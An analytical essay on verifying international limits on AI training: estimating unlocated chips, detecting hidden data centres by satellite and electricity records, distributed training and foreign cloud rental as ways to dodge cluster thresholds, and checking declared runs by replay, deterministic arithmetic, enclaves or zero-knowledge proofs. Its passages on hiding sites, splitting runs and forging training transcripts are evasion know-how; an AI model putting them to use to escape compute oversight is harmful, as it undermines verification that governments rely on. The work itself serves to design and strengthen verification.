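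Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified data centres holding only 15 per cent of the chips. That share appears to come from Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Epoch has since found many more.

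By July 2026 Epoch had counted more than 60 large sites in operation or under construction, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Their combined capacity was about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's AI compute. This implies a world total of about 44 million, with about 32 million outside the sites Epoch had identified. In November 2025 the unlocated amount was about 12.5 million. It grew even though Epoch had nearly doubled the share it could locate, because the industry had expanded so fast.

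Most of that compute is not hidden. Epoch looks for the largest sites, using news reports, satellite images and its own earlier research, and their owners usually announce them. Epoch is a small research group working from public sources, and hardly anyone is hiding sites from it, so the figures are a poor guide to what it would find if a government were hiding them.

The missing million is also a rough number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from company revenue, press reports and analysts, and its ranges mostly span a factor of two. An error of 5 per cent in the total would be as large as the missing million. The estimates cover only the five largest chip designers and do not subtract retired chips. The ownership figures are mostly estimated from sales, and nobody has checked them against chips in racks. If Nvidia sold a chip to a company in Malaysia and a smuggler then took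 it to China, the chip would still appear in the total, but under the wrong owner.

### What a million missing chips could do

At the 35 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, a 10^26 FLOP training run needs about 37,000 H100s for 90 days. A remainder of a million H100s could therefore do about 27 such runs at once.

| H100-equivalents unaccounted for | Runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, in 90 days | Time for one run using all of them |
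|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 27 | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 2 | 33 days |
| 37,000 | 1 | 90 days |
| 10,000 | none | 11 months |

Twenty-seven is an upper bound on what this remainder could do, because reaching it would require one cheater to hold every missing chip and use them all for training. The chips probably belong to many universities, small cloud firms and ordinary companies, which use them for other things. Some have broken or are still in boxes. The rest are spread across many buildings, and training across distant sites is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million only as an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Because of smuggling and errors in Epoch's count, the true amount of hidden compute could still be larger.

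Cooperation at the start of an agreement would quickly reduce the number of missing chips. Governments could require every owner to declare its chips, and manufacturers could open their sales records so that inspectors could check the declarations against them. If owners declared 90 per cent of the missing million, the remaining 100,000 could complete two training runs in 90 days. If they declared 99 per cent, the remaining 10,000 would need most of a year for one run. Declarations would not help if a government were itself hiding chips, but sales records held abroad might help inspectors trace those it had bought there.

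The longer the count is delayed, the more chips there will be to track. If the same 5 per cent share were missing from a world total of 44 million H100-equivalents, the missing 2.2 million would be enough for 59 training runs.

### What satellites can see

When inspectors have no more paper records to follow, they have to look for buildings. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. Analysts at Epoch estimate a site's power from the size of the chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, then check the result against building permits and company statements.

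Koopmanschap and Barten explain why cooling equipment can reveal large hidden data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Removing that much heat takes tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rarely economical below 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to deserve a closer look.

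A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which draws 1 megawatt, can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container and can use ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have. Sharper images would not help much in finding data centres this small, because the sites would have no distinctive features to photograph.

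The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. The limit comes from a classifier Joshua Clymer published in 2025 that distinguishes data centres from other buildings. It caught every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. The difference matters because a site with 10,000 H100s needs 11 months for a 10^26 run, while one with 3,200 needs almost three years.

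Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis. The analysis shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but does not establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already do better than public researchers.

### Electricity records

Data centres use power at a nearly constant rate day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. A utility could search its records for large, steady loads and find a data centre even if the building looked ordinary from above. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also use a site's energy consumption to estimate roughly how many FLOP it had performed, though they expect this to reveal only large violations.

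A steady load does not prove that anyone is doing AI work, because smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has 137 known sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. With a threshold of 10 megawatts, inspectors would have a long but manageable list. At 100 kilowatts, the power used by 100 H100-equivalents, a data centre would look much like millions of American businesses.

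Power records and satellite images have different weaknesses, so each can partly make up for the other's. Power records might show suspiciously high electricity use in a small building with unremarkable cooling, while satellite images might show far too many chillers on a building with a normal electricity bill. Checking both would shorten the list of possible sites more than checking either alone.

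### When someone is trying to hide

All these estimates assume that nobody is deliberately hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state could keep a site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents secret. They consider 100,000 difficult to conceal but cannot rule it out. A site of that size could complete a 10^26 run in 33 days, so the uncertainty covers the size that a treaty on frontier AI would most need to detect.

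Electricity records are the easiest to evade, because a site with its own generators may never appear in a utility's accounts. Building underground would hide a site from ordinary photographs. Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about infrared images, since heat is hard to mask, but they acknowledge that a state could also disguise its cooling. Network traffic helps little, because most of the data exchanged during training moves between chips inside the building, and the little that leaves could pass for ordinary internet use.

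Sensors can also pick up the vibration and noise of cooling machinery, including from underground sites. They have to be close to the target, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspected site but not to search a country. The best leads on a well-hidden site would probably come from people who had worked there.

### Which methods need consent

Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by whose agreement each one needs. A state can use national technical means without asking the country it suspects. Access-dependent methods need that country's permission, and hardware-dependent methods need chipmakers' cooperation. The table classifies the methods described here in the same way.

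| Method | Whose consent it needs | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nobody's | Large cooling equipment and new construction | Sites below about 10 MW, or underground |
| Customs records | Countries that export the chips | Imports beyond what declared sites need | Chips made at home |
| Financial records | Banks or their governments | Large purchases of AI hardware | Shell companies |
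| Aircraft and drones | The country below, unless covert | A closer view of the same buildings | Governments can close their airspace |
| Electricity records | Usually the utility | Large, steady loads | Other industries look similar |
| Data-centre inspections | The host country | Serial numbers and chip counts | Sites that nobody has found |
| Factory inspections | The host country | How many chips a plant makes | Secret production |
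| Location signals | Chipmakers | The region a chip is in | Older chips, and tampering |

Electricity records are hard to classify under this scheme. Wasil and colleagues count them among the methods that need no consent, because spies could steal the data. Koopmanschap and Barten assume the utility has to cooperate, which is more realistic for an international body without spies.

Trade and financial methods have the longest record. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks foreign buyers of American defence equipment before and after shipment. US banks must report suspicious payments, and in the early 2010s one such report helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. These methods suit AI chips because a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP requires a billion dollars, and few buyers could spend that much without a bank or customs office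 noticing.

Methods that work without consent cannot show how many chips are in a building. Trade records might reveal that a country had imported 50,000 more chips than it declared, and satellites might find a building with enough cooling for them. But only someone inside could read the serial numbers and match them with the undeclared chips. For most chips now in use, inspectors would have to do this by hand, because Nvidia's location checks depend on security features that its older chips lack.

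## Training spread over small sites and rented foreign computers

A developer could divide a big training run among many small groups of chips, each below the size that owners have to register. Inspectors who search for hidden data centres could miss such a run because they assume it is in one place. The developer could also rent chips in another country, where its own government has no inspectors. Chinese companies already rent foreign chips on a large scale. Nobody has published a frontier-sized run split among small sites, but the methods are improving.

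### How training works over slow links

In a data centre, groups of chips work on different parts of a batch of text and then combine their proposed changes to the weights before starting the next batch. For a model with 160 billion weights, at two bytes each, those changes come to 320 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second data-centre link carries them in about six seconds. An ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second would take seven hours, and the chips would be idle for almost all of it.

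Distributed training gets round this by exchanging less data, less often. In the best-known family of methods, called DiLoCo, each site trains a complete copy of the model on its own text for a number of steps, then sends only the total change. The sites average their changes and continue from the result. They also compress what they send and add what the compression left out to the next update. With 150-fold compression, the seven hours shrink to about three minutes, and a site that exchanges updates only every 19 steps can keep computing during the transfer. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), thought that developers could probably combine such methods to cut the traffic 10,000-fold.

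Training copies of a model separately wastes compute, because the copies diverge and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that infrequent exchanges waste 2 to 10 per cent of the compute and compression about 1 per cent. Averaging the diverging copies can waste 10 to 85 per cent, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Each site also has to fit the whole model into its chips' memory, so a developer with small sites uses a great deal of compute to train a model that is too small to make good use of it.

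The largest published run of this kind is Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet in 2026. It has 72.7 billion weights and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing, and the model matched Meta's Llama-2-70B after training on much less text. The run was far below the frontier and used about a two-hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in American state laws. But it used 48 times the compute at which Scher and colleagues would require approval, and about half the level at which they would ban training.

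### The gap in the draft treaty

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) requires owners to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on the same job. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because almost no home or office has a connection that fast, and developers considered anything slower impractical for training. The same-job test meant that the draft already prohibited secret distributed training, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that an inspector who found one 16-chip site could not easily show that it belonged to a larger network.

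Rahman, of MIRI, tested that assumption with a simulator that extrapolates the losses measured in published experiments to larger runs. The imagined cheat is well funded, keeps every site within 16 H100-equivalents, connects the sites at 100 megabits per second and has about two years to finish. The last column below gives the compute a single, well-designed cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

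| Compute reached | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent in a single cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Even at the bottom of the range, two rooms with 16 H100s each would together break the treaty's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP. The simulator assumes 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 runs at twice its usual 16-bit rating. At that speed, even one such room would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three years, rather than the six it would take at the 16-bit rate.

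At the top of the range, splitting the run is a poor way to cheat. It would take about 75,000 H100s across 4,706 sites, and the resulting model would be only as good as one from an ordinary run a fifth of the size, or 10^26 FLOP. A single cluster could do that ordinary run in the same two years with fewer than 5,000 H100s. The cluster would draw about 5 megawatts, which satellites may well miss, and its chips would cost less than $125 million at the $25,000 apiece that Rahman assumes. A government that wanted to train such a model in secret would therefore do better to hide a single cluster.

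Rahman extrapolates these figures from experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies, by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. Rahman is confident that distributed runs can cross the existing thresholds, but much less sure of the exact numbers above 10^26 FLOP. Rahman also assumes, in the cheat's favour, that it has tens of trillions of words or word fragments of fresh text to train on and goes undetected for two years. With only six months, the run of 10^24 FLOP would need eight or nine sites instead of two, which would still be easy to hide.

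Monitoring internet traffic would do little to expose distributed training. Each site in a run of 10^25 FLOP sends less than 40 megabits per second, while the average American connection uploads at 57 and downloads at 310. Encryption hides the content, and the operator can vary the timing of transfers to look like ordinary use. Capping everyone's connection at 10 megabits per second would raise the cost of that run from $31 million to $2.8 billion, but no government is likely to impose such a cap.

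### What the memory limit adds

MIRI responded by revising its definition to count memory as well as speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips compute no faster than 16 H100s, but they hold 4,000 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 1,280 for the H100s, so a site with the A100s can train a much larger model. The new definition requires owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes. An ordinary eight-chip research server has 640 gigabytes and is exempt.

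In April 2026 MIRI announced that this change closed the loophole, nearly doubled the cost of cheating and forced cheaters to use five times as many sites. Rahman's full study, published in May, keeps the factor of five but estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50 per cent more, about $46 million instead of $31 million. Rahman also accepts that the limit makes cheating harder without preventing it. The limit has no effect at either end of the table, because the cheapest arrangements for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already use 16 H100s per site, which have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory and so stay within it.

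Using more sites involves more people who might reveal the training run. MIRI's announcement described tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. The published study gives a much lower figure of 34 sites for a run of 10^25 FLOP, or about 170 if the memory limit multiplies them by five. A small, loyal team could maintain that many. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but weak against states. A chip registry with location checks is more effective against states, but only moderately so.

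### Renting chips across a border

Distributed training also makes it harder to decide who should report a run. Kryś, Sharma and Egan distinguish training by one developer across several clusters from decentralised training, in which a community contributes the chips. A single developer can file one report even if its clusters are in three countries. A community such as the one behind Covenant-72B may have no single owner of the chips and no obvious government to answer to.

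A cloud company can rent its chips to a customer anywhere in the world, who logs in, uploads code and data, and downloads the finished weights without any hardware crossing a border. This is how Chinese developers have used American chips that they are not allowed to buy. Many of them trained models in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

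Rented foreign chips supply a large but uncertain share of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates the share at about a fifth overall, and a third of the compute good enough for frontier training. In April, before it changed its model, ChinaTalk had put the overall share above a third. The frontier-grade portion equals roughly 1.2 million H100s, enough for about 32 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP each. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected rented chips to make up 24 per cent of China's compute by the end of 2026 and put three quarters of them in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

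Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia and serves Chinese customers on American chips, faces separate inquiries in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia. The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that American agents later made on-site checks with Singapore police and interviewed the company's then chief executive. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. After two years, the authorities are still trying to establish where the chips went, which is easier to determine than what they were used to compute.

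### Who declares the run

Suppose that a Chinese developer trains a model on a Singaporean company's chips in Malaysia. Each party holds a different piece of the evidence.

| Party | What it can show | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Code, data, purpose of the run, final weights | China |
| Cloud operator | Customer's name, chips and hours rented, activity logs | Singapore, and Malaysia at the site |
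| Host country | Chip imports, electricity use, entry to the building | Malaysia's own authorities |
| Chip supplier | Sales records, sometimes location signals | United States |

Only the developer can describe the run fully. The operator knows that 37,000 chips were busy for three months, but it may not know whether they were training a model or answering customers' questions. Malaysia can admit inspectors, but they would find a foreign company's data and nobody on site who could explain it.

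A workable rule would need reports from both the developer's state and the host state, because China, for example, cannot send inspectors into a foreign building where a Chinese company trains a model, and the host government knows least about the run. The developer's state would declare the run, and the host would report who rented how many chips and for how long. Aviation law similarly divides duties between the country that registers an aircraft and the one whose airline flies it. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours. If Malaysia reported that one customer had rented that many hours and no state had declared a run, the supervisory body would know whom to ask.

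That works only if the host country has joined the agreement and cloud companies know who their customers are. Most published plans don't address this. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two would require compute providers to check who their customers are, and only the MIRI draft would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

### Customer checks and the American rule

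The United States now comes closest to having a working system. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, Russia, Iran or other listed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency, set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this equals 758 H100s.

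A chip seller has to obtain the data centre's records on its customers, including their ultimate owners. If the data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes that the seller knew of a violation. The duty continues after delivery, so an operator that later switches its chips to a Chinese customer may need a licence too. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot escape the limit by splitting a job among its own buildings.

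Host countries are starting to ask for data as well. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would show how much compute a site has, but not who is using it.

The American rule may not survive in its present form. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let it regulate such sales to remote users. The bill has passed the House but is not law, and WilmerHale doubts in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the agency has authority for everything in the rule. Enforcement is also uncertain. ChinaTalk points out that BIS will decide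 licences case by case and has published no criteria. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that Chinese companies are already exploring data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious Chinese ties.

The rule exists to keep computing power from China, not for verification, and its records go to the US government. It doesn't cover chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them, so a Chinese company could still rent them in Virginia. An international body would need the same reports from American clouds, and it would have to accept rentals to Chinese customers that the chips' owners declared.

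### Which gap matters more now

For thresholds of 10^25 FLOP and above, renting foreign computers is a more serious problem today than spreading training over small sites. Developers already rent, the clusters are large enough for frontier work, and no treaty says who must report it. Renting is also easier to address, because the chips are in large commercial buildings and the operators bill their customers. Most of what an inspector needs is in company records that a host government could demand.

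A limit of 758 H100s suits that range fairly well. At 35 per cent efficiency, a cluster of that size would need 12 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, more than 14 months for 10^25 and about six weeks for 10^24. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would need far stricter customer checks, and even those would not cover the two rooms of 16 chips in Rahman's simulation, which involve no landlord or cloud company. Distributed training is therefore a bigger problem for a treaty as strict as MIRI's, but better algorithms will make it a problem for looser ones too. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, Rahman's estimated cost of secretly training a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today drops from $3.8 billion to about $31 million within two years.

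A developer could also combine the two methods by renting a few hundred chips from each of several unrelated operators and linking them itself. Each operator would see only a small customer, so somebody would have to combine every operator's customer list to notice. BIS could try this for American chips but probably not for Huawei's, and Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, according to NDTV.

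## Confirming that a declared training run happened as described

Even after a developer declares a run and the host country reports the chips used, the supervisory body has only the developer's account of what those chips computed. The developer might have added undeclared hacking tools to the training data, or continued training for a month after the reported end. Inspectors could check the developer's account by repeating the whole run and comparing the weights, but that would take as many chips and days as the original. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a run by repeating small parts of it.

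### Repeating part of a run

The method began as a way to settle who owned a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that anyone training a model should keep a log of the weights at intervals, the data used at each step, signatures of those data, and the training settings. A thief who had copied only the finished weights would lack this log and find it hard to fake. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea for governments that want to check each other's training runs, and called the log a training transcript.

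1. During the run, the developer saves regular checkpoints. Each holds the weights and the other numbers that the training program needs to resume from that point. The developer also records the settings and the exact order of the data.
2. The developer sends the supervisory body hashes of all these files and keeps the files themselves.
3. Inspectors then pick segments of the run at random. A segment is the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints.
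4. The developer loads the files for those segments onto a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have secured and that has no outside connection. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares its result with the later checkpoint.
5. If the two differ by less than an agreed tolerance, the segment passes. Only the verdict leaves the cluster.

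The developer has to send the hashes before the inspectors choose which segments to check, or it could alter only those segments. Shavit proposes that developers also send hashes of the settings and data before training starts, when nobody yet knows what weights the run will produce. The chips would also occasionally store hashes of the weights in their own memory, so that the transcript had to match evidence the developer did not write.

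### How many segments to check

If a share p of the segments is false, a randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − p, and k randomly chosen segments are all genuine with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 1 per cent of the run is false, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. In a run of 10,000 segments, those checks repeat 3 per cent of the computation. If only 0.1 per cent is false, inspectors need 3,200 checks for a 96 per cent chance, which means repeating 32 per cent of the run.

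The number of checks depends on p, not on the length of the run, so shorter segments reduce the computation needed for inspection. With 100,000 segments, 3,200 checks would repeat only 3.2 per cent of the run. But the developer would then have to store 100,000 checkpoints instead of 10,000. For a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, that would increase storage from 10 petabytes to 100.

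Even 3 per cent of a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP is a lot of computing, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 1,100 H100s 90 days. The undetected remainder can also be large, since 1 per cent of such a run is 10^24 FLOP, the size at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training altogether.

Random checks are also likely to miss a fault confined to one segment. A developer could splice two genuine runs together and present them as one, and every segment except the join would replay correctly. In a run of 10,000 segments, 300 random checks would have a 3 per cent chance of including the join. Baker and colleagues recommend adding tests that take little enough compute for inspectors to run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

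The formula assumes that an honest segment always passes and a false one always fails. Neither is guaranteed.

### Why honest replays disagree

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of a sum can change its result. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of units, and the order in which it combines their results depends on its design and on how the developer has divided the model between chips. Inspectors who repeat an honestly reported segment of a training run on different hardware therefore get slightly different weights, and the differences from each step carry into the next.

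Number formats that use fewer bits to save memory and time make this worse. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split a model across four chips instead of two and counted how many of its predicted word fragments changed. In a 4-bit format, 18 times as many changed as in the usual 16-bit one.

Inspectors could measure how much honest replays differ and accept anything within that range. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tested this with language, image and other models on ten GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI work. They compared gradients, the adjustments that the training program calculates for each weight, and examined the whole spread of differences because a single total can hide a few large errors. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, including one designed to stay inside the tolerance. The older proof-of-learning test, which compares weights, let some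 attacks through even with evidence stored for every step. Checking added 14.3 per cent to the computation.

Checking replays against a tolerance can produce false alarms. The system wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest replays when the settings matched those used to set the tolerance, and up to 1.1 per cent when they did not. If each honest segment had a 0.5 per cent chance of failing, an inspection of 300 honest segments would have a 78 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. Inspectors would therefore have to investigate a single mismatch further before making an accusation.

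The other approach is to make every machine produce identical digits, so that any mismatch is a sign that the run differed from its description. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues did this for an entire run in *OPEN-1B* (2026). Their software, written at the company Gensyn, forces every machine to add in the same order, round in the same way and draw the same random numbers. They trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 48 H100s in 29.5 days, then published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step, even on an Apple computer, and compare the hashes. If enough volunteers each replay a few steps, they can check the whole run and catch a falsification too small for random sampling to find.

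That run was tiny, at about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with ordinary software. At that rate, the 29-day frontier run described earlier would take five to six and a half months. Companies racing their competitors are unlikely to accept such a delay, and few governments would impose it.

Rhyner and colleagues greatly reduced the penalty by computing sums exactly, since an exact sum is the same in any order. In the 4-bit format, the chip's normal answer is usually already exact, so their software runs a quick check and recomputes only the doubtful answers. For some parts of the calculation, it goes straight to a slower exact method. They trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia chips and got identical results. In tests on AMD chips, the method slowed training by between 11.8 and 60.5 per cent at the larger input sizes. The method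 works only for the 4-bit format.

Getting the same answer twice on the same equipment is much easier. Rhyner and colleagues cite a slowdown of only 2 per cent for Nvidia's own training software, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the training of its V4 model repeatable from end to end. Repeatable training also makes it easier for developers to tell a programming error from random variation, so a supervisory body could ask for it without asking for much that companies do not already want.

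But inspectors would then need the same chips, arranged in the same way. American inspectors replaying a run from a Huawei cluster would have to trust Huawei chips, and Chinese inspectors would have the same problem with Nvidia chips. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a possible way round this. Its software reproduces a known GPU's arithmetic exactly on an ordinary processor, and succeeded in every test on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. So far it covers matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, but not a complete run. Donaghy's and Rhyner's teams tested hardware from Nvidia, AMD and Apple, but not from Huawei, whose chips matter most for an agreement with China.

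### Transcripts built to pass

An exact replay shows that the recorded code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not that the developer produced the later checkpoint that way. The "training" code might copy in weights that were prepared elsewhere and hidden in the data file, and a replay would still reproduce them.

Baker and colleagues, drawing on work by Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud, say inspectors need to establish that the transcript replays correctly and that nobody could have produced it without doing the declared run. The second is much harder. As Shavit points out, a cheating developer has the real transcript to work from, whereas a thief trying to claim someone else's model has only the finished weights. A government might also be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the run.

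Several rules would make forgery harder. Developers could be required to generate the starting weights from a short seed using a public random-number program. This would also stop them from presenting one long run as several short ones, each starting from the previous one's final weights, which would matter a great deal under a compute threshold. Requiring the training data to be in random order would prevent any forgery that depends on a carefully planned sequence of examples. Inspectors could also test whether each checkpoint has memorized its most recent training data unusually well, as a real one should.

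Baker and colleagues suggest making developers submit their training code as separate programs for measuring the model's error, calculating the gradients and updating the weights. Inspectors would run each program with access only to the files it needs, and could replace the gradient program with their own. A developer could then no longer copy in finished weights directly and would have to make the change look like ordinary learning.

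Researchers have tested few of these defences, and nobody has proved that they rule out every forgery. They also work poorly for reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts become the training data, so the developer cannot send a hash of the data in advance or shuffle its order. Much of post-training is therefore harder to verify than pre-training.

Inspectors would have one advantage, which is that the developer has to commit to its transcript before it knows which tests they will use. Shavit compares this to nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its methods secret. Baker and colleagues add that the supervisory body could store the programs securely and examine them again when better tests exist, so a forgery would have to withstand tests invented after it was made.

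### Keeping the secrets inside

Every replay requires putting the developer's weights, data and code on a machine that the inspectors help control. The trusted cluster is meant to make that acceptable, but nobody has built one for this purpose, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the chips. The cluster would also have to be fairly large, because a trillion weights at one byte each fill the memory of 13 H100s, without counting anything else the training program stores.

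*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check much smaller pieces. A model processes data in a series of layers, and the method divides the run by layer as well as by step. The developer hashes the numbers that cross each boundary. The checker picks a block, perhaps four layers over three steps, and a secure enclave replays only that block. The weights never leave the enclave, which is a walled-off part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside.

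Jin and colleagues designed the system for customers who pay a cloud company to adapt a model whose weights they may not see. An inspector would be in a similar position, but the party that might cheat would be a state rather than a cloud company. Jin and colleagues assume that the enclave is secure and don't consider attacks on it. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can generally defeat its protections, and a state inspected in its own data centre would have that access. Inspectors would at least need to examine the hardware for damage afterwards.

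The other two systems protect secrets less. The system from Su and colleagues does not keep the data private during a dispute, and Donaghy and colleagues published everything. An international body would need a system that combines the exactness of Donaghy's method, the secrecy of Jin's, and hardware that rival governments trust, and no existing system does.

### Proofs instead of replays

Zero-knowledge proofs could, in principle, remove the need for the trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets anyone check that a stated computation was carried out correctly, without seeing its private inputs. The developer would do all the computing needed to produce the proof, and inspectors could check it within seconds on any computer they chose.

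The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to generate the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews current systems and finds that the largest models with proofs of training have between 3 and 13 billion weights. Those proofs cover only the training of an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. Proving a single step takes 122 to 249 seconds on one data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for a frontier run, proving 29 days of training on the same chips would take about 80 years.

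This is partly because proofs use long whole numbers, while AI chips get their speed from short, approximate ones. A proof must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For a model with 7 billion weights, one step of adapter training uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, processed one layer at a time.

Other systems have reduced the time needed to produce a proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per adapter step, and combines the steps into a final proof that a laptop can check in about 0.2 seconds. Proving ordinary training, in which every weight changes, is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition model.

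Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving only how well the finished model performs. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and the developer commits to its weights before the auditor reveals the test material. The developer then proves the score its model achieved. The work needed for the proof does not grow with the length of the training. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds and checking them took less than half a second, though the team measured those operations separately in a prototype. Because the proof covers only the finished model, it would not show whether the weights came from the declared run or from a longer, secret one.

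Proof of a full frontier training run is therefore a long way off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 monitoring and enforcement methods, and classes cryptographic proof of training as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

### Accounting for the rest of the chips

Even a perfect proof of one run would not show whether a second run took place on the same site. A developer with 100,000 H100s could provide a flawless transcript of a job that used 37,000 of them without mentioning the other 63,000.

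In compute accounting, inspectors calculate how many chip-hours a site had available, subtract those used by verified work, and assess whether enough remain for a violation. Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s provide 216 million chip-hours. A training run of 10^26 FLOP at 35 per cent efficiency uses about 80 million, so the developer would have to explain the other 136 million, perhaps as inference, experiments and idle time. Inspectors could check the inference by regenerating a random sample of the model's answers.

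The subtraction described earlier depends on how efficiently the chips worked. A replay can show how many operations a job contained, but not how long the original took. Baker and colleagues report that chips may run at under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their rated speed, depending on the job, and that training runs commonly reach about 50 per cent.

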